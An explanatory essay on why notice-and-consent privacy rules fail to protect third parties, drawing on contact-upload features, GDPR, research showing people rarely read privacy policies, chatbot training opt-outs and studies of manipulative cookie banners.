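# Why notice and consent struggles to govern technologies that harm third parties

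## What is notice and consent, and what is an externality?

Notice and consent is a form of regulation in which a firm discloses what it will do and a person's agreement makes it permissible. Much privacy law works this way, and ticking a box marked "I agree" is a common example. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not part of it. When one person agrees to a technology that affects somebody else, that effect is an externality.

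Suppose a woman installs a messaging app and accepts its terms. When the app offers to find people she knows, she taps "allow" and uploads her address book. It holds a few hundred phone numbers, including those of her sister, her dentist and a man who once sold her a car. Only she has agreed to the upload, and most of the others will never hear of it.

Features of this sort are common. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), a ChatGPT user who connects her contacts lets the company upload information from her address book, check which of her contacts already use its services and tell her if others join later. On a help page for people without accounts, OpenAI (2026) explains that it converts each phone number into a code, a step known as hashing, and compares the codes with those of existing accounts. It deletes the contact list after the matching and keeps no names, but the codes may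 stay on its servers so that it can make a match if the dentist signs up next year. Even this fairly restrained design can leave the dentist's number, in coded form, linked to the account of the patient who uploaded it.

### What the click does

If a firm copied the contents of the woman's phone without asking, she would have a grievance and quite possibly a lawsuit. Once she taps "allow", the same copying is a service to her. The philosopher and law professor Heidi Hurd calls this effect of consent "moral magic". In his 2024 law review article *Murky Consent*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove quotes her as saying that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". The physical act may be the same, but the person on the receiving end no longer has a complaint.

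In each of Hurd's examples, the person consents to something that is hers to permit. The host can turn a trespass into a dinner party in her own house, but not in her neighbour's. Bietti (2020), in *Consent as a Free Pass*, borrows from moral philosophy the picture of consent as a gate that a person opens to let others in, and thinks that digital consent mostly works like that. When the app's user opens the gate to her phone, she also gives access to her dentist's number. He did give it to her, and people often pass on phone numbers, but he gave it to her so that she could book appointments. Her tap cannot settle any complaint he has about other uses.

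### From fair information practices to the GDPR

The model began as something more demanding than a box to tick. In the early 1970s the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) asked a committee under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation to study what computers were doing to records about people. The committee heard more than 100 witnesses and in 1973 published its findings as HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. It proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice that rested on five principles:

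- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People must have a way to find out what a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must have a way to stop information obtained for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must have a way to correct a record about themselves.
- Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable for the intended use and take precautions against misuse.

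Consent appears in only one of the five principles, and the committee wanted criminal penalties and civil remedies to enforce them all. It also declined to give individuals sole control over their records, because it thought a record usually reflects a relationship in which both sides have an interest. The committee called this "mutuality". It saw "nothing inherently unfair in trading some measure of privacy for a benefit", as long as both parties helped set the terms.

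Mutuality makes sense for a patient and a hospital, or a worker and a pension office, but not for the dentist, who has no dealings with the app. The principle about new purposes seems to help him if read literally, since the firm is using his number for something he never had in mind. But the committee was thinking of people who knew, or could find out, which organisations held files on them.

When commerce moved online in the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, adopted a reduced version of the committee's idea. Its 1998 report to Congress listed notice, choice, access and security as the accepted principles, but in practice notice and choice became the main ones. Solove quotes the agency's claim that consumers could exercise choice "by simply clicking a box on the computer screen". Websites had already begun to post privacy policies voluntarily,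 and the FTC gave those policies some force by treating a broken promise in one of them as a deceptive trade practice. This kind of enforcement did not reach a firm that described an unpleasant practice and then carried it out, because the firm had broken no promise. In 1999 Congress wrote the approach into the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which requires banks and other financial institutions to send customers a privacy notice and let them refuse some sharing of their data. By 2023 about a dozen US states had passed consumer privacy laws, all of which Solove classes as mainly notice plus a right to refuse.

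The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives consent a smaller and stricter role. A firm needs a lawful basis for handling personal data, and consent is one of six. The other five apply when processing is necessary to carry out a contract with the person, meet a legal obligation, protect someone's vital interests, perform a task in the public interest, or pursue the "legitimate interests" of the firm or someone else. A firm can't rely on legitimate interests if the person's own interests and rights outweigh them.

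OpenAI relies on its own and its users' legitimate interests, rather than consent, to process the phone numbers of people who have no account. Depending on where he lives, the dentist may have the right to see the data, have it erased or object to its use, but the company warns that his ability to use those rights "may be limited" because the import takes only seconds. That reason applies more to the contact list, which the company deletes, than to the codes, which it may keep.

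### Opt-out and opt-in

Opt-out consent is agreement that the law presumes unless the person objects. It is the usual US model, also called notice and choice. Opt-in consent counts only if the person actively gives it. The GDPR uses this model for consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", so a box that the firm has ticked in advance does not qualify. The firm must also be able to prove that it obtained consent, and the person may withdraw it later. US federal law also requires opt-in consent in some cases, such as a parent's express consent before a website collects data from a young child.

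An opt-out app would upload the user's address book, disclose this in its privacy policy and offer a switch in the settings to stop the uploads. If she never touched the switch, her inaction would count as agreement. An opt-in app would have to ask her first.

The default matters a good deal because most people leave it alone. Solove cites a survey in which only 0.5% of banking customers had opted out. That figure is equally consistent with customers being content and with their never having opened the notice. Solove judges an opt-in rule far superior because it at least produces an identifiable act of consent. But he worries that firms may treat an explicit "yes" as a licence to use data more aggressively than they would if customers had only stayed silent. The worry is plausible, though he has no measurements to support it.

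None of this alters the dentist's position. Under either rule the person whose silence or tap counts is the app's user.

### The case for consent

The oldest argument for notice and consent is respect for autonomy. Letting adults say yes or no treats them as capable of running their own lives, even when they choose badly. Solove thinks most privacy consent is a fiction, but he accepts that people would seldom get to decide anything if the law threw out every choice made in haste or partial ignorance. His own reform would keep consent and narrow what it authorises.

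People also have different preferences about their data. Some would trade their shopping history for a discount, or let an app follow their location because the map works better. Others would pay to avoid both. A single rule will disappoint one group or the other, while a choice can satisfy both. Relying on consent also means a regulator doesn't need to find out what each person prefers, which no agency could do. The HEW committee had a related doubt about creating a central agency to license all computer record systems. It thought the systems were so numerous and varied that licensing would be complicated and costly and might block useful applications.

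Economists also argue that when customers can refuse, the threat that they will leave disciplines firms without much work by the state. On this view, a requirement to disclose helps customers see when they should leave. Corren (2023) describes this argument in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* and then criticizes it.

These are good arguments, and they may be sufficient for a purchase that affects only the buyer. They are much weaker when the choice affects other people. The app's user knows her own tastes better than any official does, but she has no such knowledge of her dentist's tastes. He cannot punish the firm by leaving, because he was never its customer. John Stuart Mill recognized this limit in *On Liberty* (1859), a main source of the autonomy argument. His sphere of individual choice included conduct that affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived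 consent and participation" (quoted in Solove).

### Harms outside the agreement

Pollution from a paper mill is an example of an externality. The mill sells paper to a printer at a price that suits them both, but its waste runs into a river, and the fishermen downstream catch less. The mill and the printer may know all about the waste, and neither has tricked or pressured the other. The price of the paper still doesn't include the cost to the fishermen, which is why economists treat externalities as a market failure that willing buyers and sellers do not correct by themselves.

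The effect can also be a benefit. If the app reunites the woman with a cousin who had lost touch and is delighted to hear from her, the cousin gains from the woman's click. Many other effects are too slight to bother anyone. People talk about their friends, photograph them and write down their addresses, and a rule requiring permission each time would be unworkable. Affecting someone without asking them is therefore not necessarily wrong, and judging it requires looking at how much harm it does and to whom.

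A third party here is a person affected by an agreement they did not make. Sometimes we can identify these people. One example is a fisherman whose nets come up empty because of an agreement between others. Another is a dentist who keeps his private number from his patients, but whom an app now suggests to strangers as a contact. The dentist suffers the harm himself, and the firm behind the app could in principle have asked for his consent.

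Other harms fall on groups. If many members of a support group upload their contacts to an app, the firm that runs it could work out from the overlaps who belongs to the group, including members who never installed the app. An insurer or employer who learned this might treat all the members differently. One member's consent would not solve the problem, because it would expose the others too.

Other harms fall on society at large, by damaging a condition that everybody shares. If a few firms collect enough address books, it becomes hard for anyone to have a phone number that those firms cannot link to a circle of acquaintances. People may grow warier about giving out their numbers. No single upload causes this, and the firm has no list of people whose permission would cover it. Caspar Weinberger, the cabinet secretary who received the HEW committee's findings, was thinking on this scale when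 he wrote his foreword, which grouped the computer with the car, the skyscraper and the jet airplane as inventions with consequences that society might not want "thrust upon us without warning".

### Defective and missing consent

Consent can therefore fail in two largely unrelated ways. It is defective when a person was asked but did not understand or could not realistically refuse, and missing when a person is affected but was never asked.

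A recent Italian case shows defective consent and a remedy for it. On 14 November 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Meta €805 million over a Facebook feature that looks through the photos on Android phones and suggests some to post. *Italy's Garante fines Meta €805m over Facebook access to Android photos* (Wraight, 2026) reports that one permission request covered the whole app and several unrelated functions, the notice before it read "enable other features", and the photo feature was on by default. Users who tapped "allow" could not tell that they were giving Facebook access to their photo archive. The Garante gave Meta 60 days to ask again, through a separate prompt that explains the feature and how to disable it, and to keep the feature off until people agree, even for those who had already given the old permission.

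If Meta complies, the phone's owner will be much better placed to decide. But the photos on a phone also show many other people, such as friends at a party, somebody's children and strangers in the background. The new prompt will not go to them, so even perfect wording would not change their position.

The same holds for the address book, because every remedy for defective consent helps the person who was asked. A shorter notice or a plainer question helps the app's user understand what she is agreeing to, and a real option to refuse gives her more freedom. None of these informs the dentist or gives him a say. Even a well-informed user may not refuse on his behalf, since she gets the convenience and he bears any risk.

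An honest notice would probably prompt some considerate people to think of their contacts and decline. But they would be doing so out of kindness, and the dentist would still depend on everyone who has his number being that considerate.

Philosophers disagree about whether harm to third parties undermines the user's own consent. Bietti holds that consent is morally effective only if it does not significantly harm third parties, so a serious enough harm to the dentist would make the woman's agreement morally ineffective. A milder view is that her agreement is valid for her own data but has no bearing on the dentist's. The difference matters little to him, since he has not given up his complaint on either view.

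A firm that lacks the dentist's consent could conceivably ask him for it, though it would have to contact him on a number he has not agreed to let it use. Asking the members of the support group is harder, because their answers may conflict and each one's answer affects the rest. The firm has no particular person to ask when the whole public is affected.

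## Do people read and understand privacy policies?

When the woman with the messaging app taps "allow", the law treats her as having had the chance to read how the firm will use her contacts and chosen to go ahead. Researchers have tested whether people read such terms by recording what shoppers click on and by planting absurd clauses in a contract, and they found that nearly everyone skips the documents. Other researchers asked users what they think their privacy settings do, and many had the wrong idea.

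### Who opens the fine print

The best field evidence concerns software licences, which, like privacy policies, reach buyers as a link to a long legal text they can ignore. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence, and most who opened it read only a small part.

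Bakos and colleagues (2009) explained the method in an earlier version of the paper, which had a slightly smaller sample. A research company had recruited a panel of US households who agreed to install a program that recorded every web page they visited and how long they stayed. The data came from January 2007. Many visitors to a software firm's site only want a manual or a patch, so the researchers used three definitions of a "shopper", from anyone who viewed two pages to only people who began to check out. Under all three, about 0.1% or 0.2% of shoppers opened the licence. The researchers also counted anyone who spent more than a second on the licence page as a reader, which is generous.

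People say they read such contracts more often than the browsing data suggests. In a survey that Bakos and colleagues cite, 4% of the law students who shopped online said they generally read them, at least twenty times the rate in that data.

### The informed minority

Economists and lawyers have long known that most buyers don't read contracts, but many of them thought this didn't matter because of the "informed minority" theory, which Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde set out in 1979. The theory assumes that some buyers compare terms, others ignore them, and the seller can't tell them apart. A harsh term saves the seller a little money on every customer but drives away the careful ones. If there are enough careful buyers, losing them costs more than the term saves, so the seller offers decent terms to everybody. Buyers who don't read the terms are then protected too, as a beneficial externality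 of other people's reading.

Schwartz and Wilde gave an example in which a third of buyers comparing prices was enough to produce a competitive price for all, and they thought contract terms could work in a similar way. The share required depends on the seller's costs. US courts have nonetheless relied on the general idea. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that came inside a shrink-wrapped software package. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that competition among vendors, "not judicial revision of a package's contents", protects consumers.

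The 0.2% of customers who read the licence fall far short of a third. Bakos and colleagues also checked whether so small a group could matter to a seller. They estimated that offering one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support, would cost a firm more than losing every customer who read the licence. They thought this would probably still be true if readers were ten or even a hundred times as common.

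If careful shoppers pushed firms to offer better terms, contracts that people can read before they pay should be better than contracts they see only afterwards. In an interview for NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print*, Marotta-Wurgler said that she had compared more than 500 software contracts and found that those shown only after payment were no worse. She concluded that the informed minority argument does not hold "in this market", but left open whether it might in others. This does not prove that the terms are bad, because firms may behave well for other reasons, such as fear for their reputation.

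Even if the theory worked, it would do little for the woman's dentist. Careful readers of a messaging app's terms may insist that the firm keep their own messages private but give little thought to what it does with the phone numbers they upload.

### Why people skip them

Jonathan Obar of York University in Toronto and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch of the University of Connecticut invented a social network called NameDrop to test whether people would notice outrageous terms when signing up. They told 543 undergraduates that their university wanted an evaluation of the site. According to UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox*, the students had to accept a privacy policy and terms of service of 4,000 to 8,000 words, which the researchers had modelled on those of sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook. The researchers added a clause that gave NameDrop the student's first-born child, and another that let it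 share all its data with the US National Security Agency, which might affect the student's chances of getting a job or a bank loan.

About 98% of the students accepted the terms. That is weaker evidence than it seems that they hadn't read them, because a student who noticed the clause about the child could have taken it for a joke and accepted anyway. The time they spent is better evidence. Three-quarters used a quick "join" option that skipped the privacy policy. The others spent about a minute on it, though an average adult would need an estimated 30 minutes to read it. Afterwards, nine students mentioned the child and eleven raised concerns about data sharing.

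One student wrote that reading privacy policies is "a hassle" when the site itself offers something much more interesting. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor found that the median policy on popular websites ran to about 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading a policy of that length for each site would take about 244 hours, or roughly six working weeks.

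People would have to spend this much time reading to follow the notice-and-consent model, and almost nobody does. The estimate includes sites that a person visits only once, for a few seconds. Reading only the policies of the services that hold most of her data would take far less time, but she would have to guess which services those are before reading any policies.

### Chatbots

People can type almost anything into a chatbot, including details they would never enter in a form, so its privacy policy ought to matter more than most. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions, dated from 2021 to 2025, of the policies of companies that provide large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These versions averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than the 2,178-word average for ordinary software and websites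 in March 2019.

That comparison probably overstates what is special about AI. The baseline is several years older than most of the chatbot policies, and it mixes popular services with obscure ones. Tao and colleagues mention that the policies of popular software already averaged about 3,200 words in 2018, and the AI companies' policies are only about 5% longer. Vagueness has also risen little. Three in four sentences in the 2025 policies contained a hedging word such as "might" or "sometimes", compared with 72% in general software policies in 2021. Difficulty has risen more clearly. The median Flesch-Kincaid score, which converts word and sentence length into years of US schooling, rose from 13.2 for ordinary policies in 2019 to 15.7 for AI companies' policies in 2025, a level that requires most of a university education.

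*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to see what their privacy policies permit, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Anthropic had previously asked users to opt in, but announced in August 2025 that it would switch to opt-out. It now keeps chats for 30 days if the user refuses training and for five years otherwise. The paper found no clear way to opt out in Amazon's or Meta's documents. Companies generally don't train on business customers' data unless those customers agree.

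Ordinary users who don't opt out of training are treated as having agreed to it, and few opt out. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, which Tao and colleagues cite, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. Only 15 of them (7%) had opted out. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of the invitation to avoid attracting people who already worried about it.

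On its own this number is as ambiguous as the 0.5% of bank customers whom Solove mentions, but Malki and colleagues' other questions show that ignorance and contentment both play a part. Only 61 people knew that they could opt out, so the company had in effect decided for the other 150. But at most 15 of those 61 had opted out, and 74% of the whole sample said that training on chats worried them slightly or not at all.

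People may be this calm partly because they wrongly think they can undo a disclosure later. When Malki and colleagues showed people a mock settings page and asked what opting out would do, 54% correctly answered that it applies only to future training. Another 36% thought the company would also remove what the model had already learned from their chats, and 10% thought the setting would do nothing. Almost half believed that deleting their chats would make the model lose what it had learned from them immediately or within a few days. No company is known to offer such removal at scale, because taking one person's data out of a trained model is very hard.

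Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, found even less awareness in a larger sample. In June and July 2024, they surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. Just over half did not know that a company could use their data to improve its models, and only 14% knew they could opt out.

Still, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82% of survey respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. Perhaps they were picturing a person reading their conversations, which is easier to imagine than a model learning from them.

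All these surveys rely on what people say about themselves, and some of it is hard to believe. Nearly a quarter of Malki's participants claimed to have read their chatbot's privacy policy or terms of use. Even allowing for the difference between a chatbot and a software shop, that is far more than one or two in 1,000.

### Do better notices help?

If people ignore notices because the link is hard to find, a more prominent link should help. The American Law Institute, a body of US lawyers and judges that drafts model rules, took this view of software contracts. According to the law review article *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, the institute's drafters expected disclosure to create an informed minority.

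More prominent disclosure works only if more people read the terms and what they read affects what they buy. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) tested both steps using browsing data on software shoppers. A more prominent link had little effect on how many people opened the licence, and those who did open it were just as likely to buy when its terms heavily favoured the seller. The second result is less secure than the first because so few people open these licences that it must rest on a small group.

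Simpler notices have not worked much better. In an experiment reported in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton of the University of Chicago's law school asked people for intimate personal information and showed them either a conventional privacy notice or a simplified one, in some cases styled as a warning label. Simplifying the notice made little or no difference to how well people understood it or how much they were willing to reveal.

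Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*, tested whether layout affects how well people understand privacy policies. They combined the policies of four social media companies into one text of about 2,000 words and tracked the eye movements of 48 participants, mostly university students, as they looked at it. One group scrolled through plain text, another opened collapsible sections, and a third had collapsible sections with a one-sentence preview of each. Participants averaged 63% on a test afterwards, and the layout made no significant difference. With only 15 to 17 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. People who looked at the text for longer scored somewhat higher, so the text was not too difficult for them.

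The participants liked the collapsible sections best and felt most in control when using them, but they understood no more. Xiao and colleagues worry that a pleasant design may give people a false sense of having understood. They see a similar pattern in earlier research on privacy labels, comics and condensed summaries, which people found easier to use but which did not consistently improve their understanding.

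App store privacy labels, which condense a firm's data practices into a standard panel, can also be inaccurate. In *SoK*, Pan, LaChance and colleagues (2026) reviewed 290 papers on privacy documents and found widespread inconsistencies, especially between labels and the policies they are supposed to condense. A user who reads only the label may therefore be misled, and she won't discover the mistake unless she reads the policy too.

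The newest idea is to have an AI system read the policy for the user. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer tools that answer questions about their own documents, as Tao and colleagues note. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (Kalvakuntla, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more independent tool that sorts the clauses of any policy, scores the risks and is meant to warn people before they enter sensitive data. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.76 at classifying clauses, against 0.68 for a language model that only summarised the text. The paper also reports that people who used the tool understood policies better, but it gives neither the number of participants nor their scores, so this is weak evidence.

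Language models are improving fast, and future assistants may summarize privacy policies with very few mistakes, but users would still have only the choices that firms give them. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (Susser, 2019) gives the example of grandparents who must accept a social network's privacy policy or go without pictures of their grandchildren. A perfect summary would tell them exactly what they were giving up, but many would still feel unable to refuse.

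*Three Systemic Problems With the Privacy Notice Ecosystem* (2026) argues that decades of redesign have achieved so little partly because firms use the same document to inform users and to protect themselves legally, and legal protection wins when the two aims conflict. It also argues that data practices have become too complicated for any notice to convey. The first point seems stronger, because a company lawyer will usually choose a sentence that covers every future use of the data over a plain one.

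### Readers other than users

Susser accepts most of the case against notice and consent, including the need for stricter rules, but he thinks the critics are wrong to reject notice along with consent. People can't understand the choices or realistically refuse, and they face far too many of them. In his view, these objections apply to consent but not to notice, which the FTC had listed as a separate principle and which may be worth having for other reasons. He adds that strict privacy laws may never pass in the United States, so it would be a mistake to give up one of the few established tools of transparency in the hope of getting them.

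Even when users skip privacy policies, regulators, journalists and researchers can read them. The FTC can hold a firm to its privacy policy only if the firm has published one. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over alleged breaches of the GDPR, OpenAI made its disclosures clearer and gave users more control over training. Tao and colleagues could trace the change by comparing successive versions of OpenAI's policy. King and colleagues could compare six companies' practices largely because the companies had put them in writing.

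Professional readers can also help people who would never read the policy. Anthropic once renamed its notice on model training "Non-user Privacy Policy". Few non-users are likely to look it up, just as the dentist is unlikely to study the terms of an app he doesn't have. A regulator might read such documents, and could act on what she found without waiting for the dentist to complain.

Regulators can hold companies to their privacy notices only if the notices are complete and definite, and at present they often aren't. King and colleagues had to open a new account with each chatbot to find all the documents that applied to it, and they worked through six for OpenAI alone. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a message in the chatbot's interface. Several companies wrote only that they "may" use people's data for training. That wording makes no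 difference to users who don't read the policy, but a regulator needs a definite promise to prove that a company broke it.

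## Do cookie banners record what people want?

People can accept a privacy policy without doing anything, so their acceptance is poor evidence of what they think. Cookie banners ask for a click, and European websites have collected these clicks for years. But the clicks are an unreliable measure of who minds being tracked, because people's answers change when a designer moves a button. Some sites also track people who have refused.

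### From the click to the advertiser

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device and reads later. Some cookies keep her logged in or record what is in her basket. Others belong to outside trackers, the advertising and analytics companies whose code runs on many sites. Each company gives her browser an ID number, so it can recognise the browser on both a news site and a pharmacy's site.

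Many sites leave the banner to a specialist firm. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard that many of these firms follow, the Transparency & Consent Framework of the advertising industry body IAB. The framework divides data use into eleven purposes, such as creating a profile for personalised advertising or measuring an advert's performance. When the visitor clicks, the firm turns her answers into a short code, saves it on her device and makes it available to the advertising companies that work with the site. A site can work with many such companies. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) reproduces a banner from a German magazine's site that offered an opt-out for €4 and warned that otherwise 207 companies might profile the visitor.

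If a visitor clicks "reject" on a cookie banner, the code should record a refusal, the outside trackers should set no cookies, and the site should keep only the cookies it needs to work. One of those cookies usually stores the refusal, so a visitor who clears her cookies to protect her privacy will see the banner again.

In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, unless a service the user asked for needs it. A site therefore can't skip consent by citing its legitimate interests, the legal basis OpenAI uses for the phone numbers of people without accounts. The GDPR sets the standard for consent. It bans pre-ticked boxes, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in the *Planet49* case in 2019, and requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. The French regulator also tells sites in its guidance to make refusing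 as easy as accepting. No law requires a banner as such, and a site that sets only necessary cookies doesn't need one.

### What happens when the buttons move

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people towards a choice they would not otherwise make. Cookie banners often have a bright "accept" button beside a grey "reject", a pre-ticked box, or a reject option available only through a settings menu.

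In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the cookie banner on a German website and recorded what more than 80,000 visitors did. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner at the lower left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when they had a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons and pre-ticked boxes also had a large effect on their choices. The researchers concluded that if sites asked about each purpose and left every box unticked, as they think the GDPR requires, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to outside trackers. That figure probably understates a little how many people would tolerate tracking, since visitors gain nothing obvious by ticking boxes and may ignore the banner without minding the cookies.

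The best-known number in this debate comes from a much smaller experiment. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues showed 40 people different banners as they browsed. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the page or sat at its edge made no difference. The party Volt Europa now quotes the 22 points in its petition *Kill the Cookie Banner!* without mentioning that the experiment had 40 participants. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the sample was too small and unrepresentative to show how large the effect is in the general public.

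In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) tested designs that steer people toward agreeing and designs that steer them toward refusing. In an experiment on the first kind, they told 228 people that the study was about first impressions of web design and asked them to look at eight news sites. Each site opened with a consent request that used a different combination of three dark patterns, and one request used none. The patterns were a preselected "agree", a blue "agree" button, and a "manage options" button in place of "do not agree". The requests mentioned no benefit from being tracked, so a person weighing advantages against disadvantages should have refused. Most participants agreed to every request, whatever its design. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how much thought they gave each decision at 21 on average, and how much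 control they felt they had over their data at 32.

The dark patterns could do little to increase agreement because people were already agreeing. In a second experiment, with 255 participants, Graßl and colleagues therefore reversed the designs and called them "bright patterns". Preselecting refusal or hiding "agree" behind an extra step moved people towards refusing, but colouring the button did not.

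In *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (2024), Bielova, Litvine and colleagues found a stronger effect of highlighting when they tested six banners on 3,947 people in France for the country's data protection authority. A banner that highlighted the option to decline substantially changed what people chose. The design participants saw first also influenced their answers on the neutral banners that followed. The researchers measured this only over a short period, but if it also happens over months, even a fair banner will partly record habits that people learned from unfair ones.

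Banner designs can steer people towards refusing as well as accepting, so a refusal from someone who couldn't find the "agree" button is no better evidence of what she wants than an acceptance obtained by a trick. There is also no obviously neutral design to compare against. Two equal buttons remove one kind of pressure, but Utz and colleagues found that people's choices also depend on whether the banner asks a yes-or-no question or lists categories.

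People may still care about tracking, but most probably have a weak or vague opinion about any particular site and a much stronger wish to see the page. The law also rightly distinguishes between steering people into refusing, which loses the site some advertising income, and steering them into accepting, which gives it a permission they may not have meant to give.

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* that participants in laboratory studies may accept cookies out of habit, or because they trust researchers to look after their data. Surveys have the opposite weakness, because people describe themselves as more careful than they are. Bećirović and colleagues cite a 2024 poll of about 1,000 internet users, conducted for a German industry association, in which 24% said they accept all cookies,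 21% that they reject them all and 33% that they customise their choices. They also cite a company's 2023 record of actual behaviour, in which 68% ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% rejected everything and 0.4% opened the detailed settings. The samples differ, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between the 33% who said they customise their choices and the 0.4% who opened the settings.

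### Does "reject" work?

Even a considered refusal doesn't protect anyone if the site ignores it. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), Matte, Bielova and Santos examined 1,426 European sites whose banners used the IAB standard, comparing the consent each site stored with the visitor's actual choice. On 141 sites, consent was recorded before the visitor had chosen. In closer tests of 560 sites, 27 recorded consent after the visitor had explicitly refused, and 54% showed at least one suspected violation, most often pre-ticked options.

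A small minority of sites falsified refusals outright. But none of the advertising companies that read the false code can tell its "yes" from a real one. The visitor can't tell either, because the banner disappears when she clicks "reject" whether or not the trackers stop.

The newest measurements show that the problem has persisted despite several years of fines. Singh and colleagues built a program that compares the cookies present when a site loads with those present after accepting, refusing or closing the banner. They ran it on 14,000 sites in the EU, the US and the global top rankings. Sites often set cookies before consent or despite a refusal, and frequently made it hard to withdraw consent. Those that obstructed withdrawal set 25% more cookies on average. The obstruction may not have caused the extra cookies, because companies that depend heavily on tracking have reason both to set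 more cookies and to make withdrawal difficult.

Banner design has improved. Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 banners on popular British sites and found that 11.8% met their minimum reading of the law. Grossman and colleagues visited 2,579 sites in December 2024 and found fully compliant banners on 45% of the relevant ones, meaning banners with an "accept" button, a "reject" button and a way to set detailed preferences. The samples and tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but published studies from 2019 to 2024 also suggest that compliance has improved.

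Compliant banners can still steer people toward sharing their data. Grossman and colleagues used a computer vision model that predicts which parts of an image will attract the eye, and found that 38% of the compliant banners drew attention to the button that permits data sharing. Looking only for a highlighted button would have caught 27%. The rest relied on size, placement or turning "reject" into a plain text link. If both of their percentages hold, a little over a quarter of the relevant sites had a banner that complied and did not steer. EU sites were about 48% more likely than others to steer. Perhaps sites that can no longer hide the option to refuse make the option to accept more attractive instead.

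An audit of which buttons a banner has can also miss the effort needed to use them. In *The Privacy Placebo*, Guo and Wei (2026) propose a score for the work a visitor must do to use any option other than "accept". It adds up how far she has to scroll, how long she waits, how many hidden panels she must open and how often keyboard navigation loops. A person who can't use a mouse may be unable to reach a "reject" button even when there is one. Guo and Wei ran this audit on 500 sites, on phones and computers. The score describes only the interface, and they do not claim that it predicts what people understand or choose.

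Clearer wording can make cookie banners easier to read. Bećirović and colleagues replaced the legal terms in the banner texts of 200 sites with plain descriptions of the same purposes, which lowered the reading level from college graduate to seventh grade. But plain language could not supply legally required information that a banner had left out.

Consent boxes elsewhere on the web are no better. *Breaking the Illusion* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examined forms for subscribing or booking a demonstration, and found violations on 94.1% of those that asked for consent. Some violations are formal, such as not explaining how to withdraw, but others record a refusal as consent. One magazine's form asked people to tick a box if they did *not* want promotional emails, so leaving it empty, the usual way to decline, signed them up.

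### Choosing once

If each site's banner distorts the answer, one remedy is to have someone other than the site design the question. Apple did this for iPhone apps in April 2021. An app that wants to track its user across other companies' apps and websites must now ask through a box that Apple designed, with the options "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". If the user refuses, the phone withholds the advertising ID that trackers use to recognise it. Users can also turn off all these requests in advance.

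When Apple began requiring apps to ask permission for tracking in 2021, many people refused. The analytics firm Flurry estimated that about 4% of US users allowed tracking in the first weeks, though firms that counted only people who had seen the prompt reported much higher figures. Meta told investors in early 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion in sales that year. Many of the same people presumably click "accept" on websites every day. Apple's prompt isn't neutral either, since few advertisers would choose the word "track", but it is the same in every app and people can refuse with one tap.

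A refusal still didn't end tracking. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after Apple began requiring apps to ask permission to track users. On average, the apps contained about as many tracking tools as before, and a few had begun to derive a substitute ID from other details of the phone. Apple also had its own interests. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined it €150 million, partly because users had to consent twice to allow tracking by an outside company but had to refuse only once. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but objected to how Apple pursued it.

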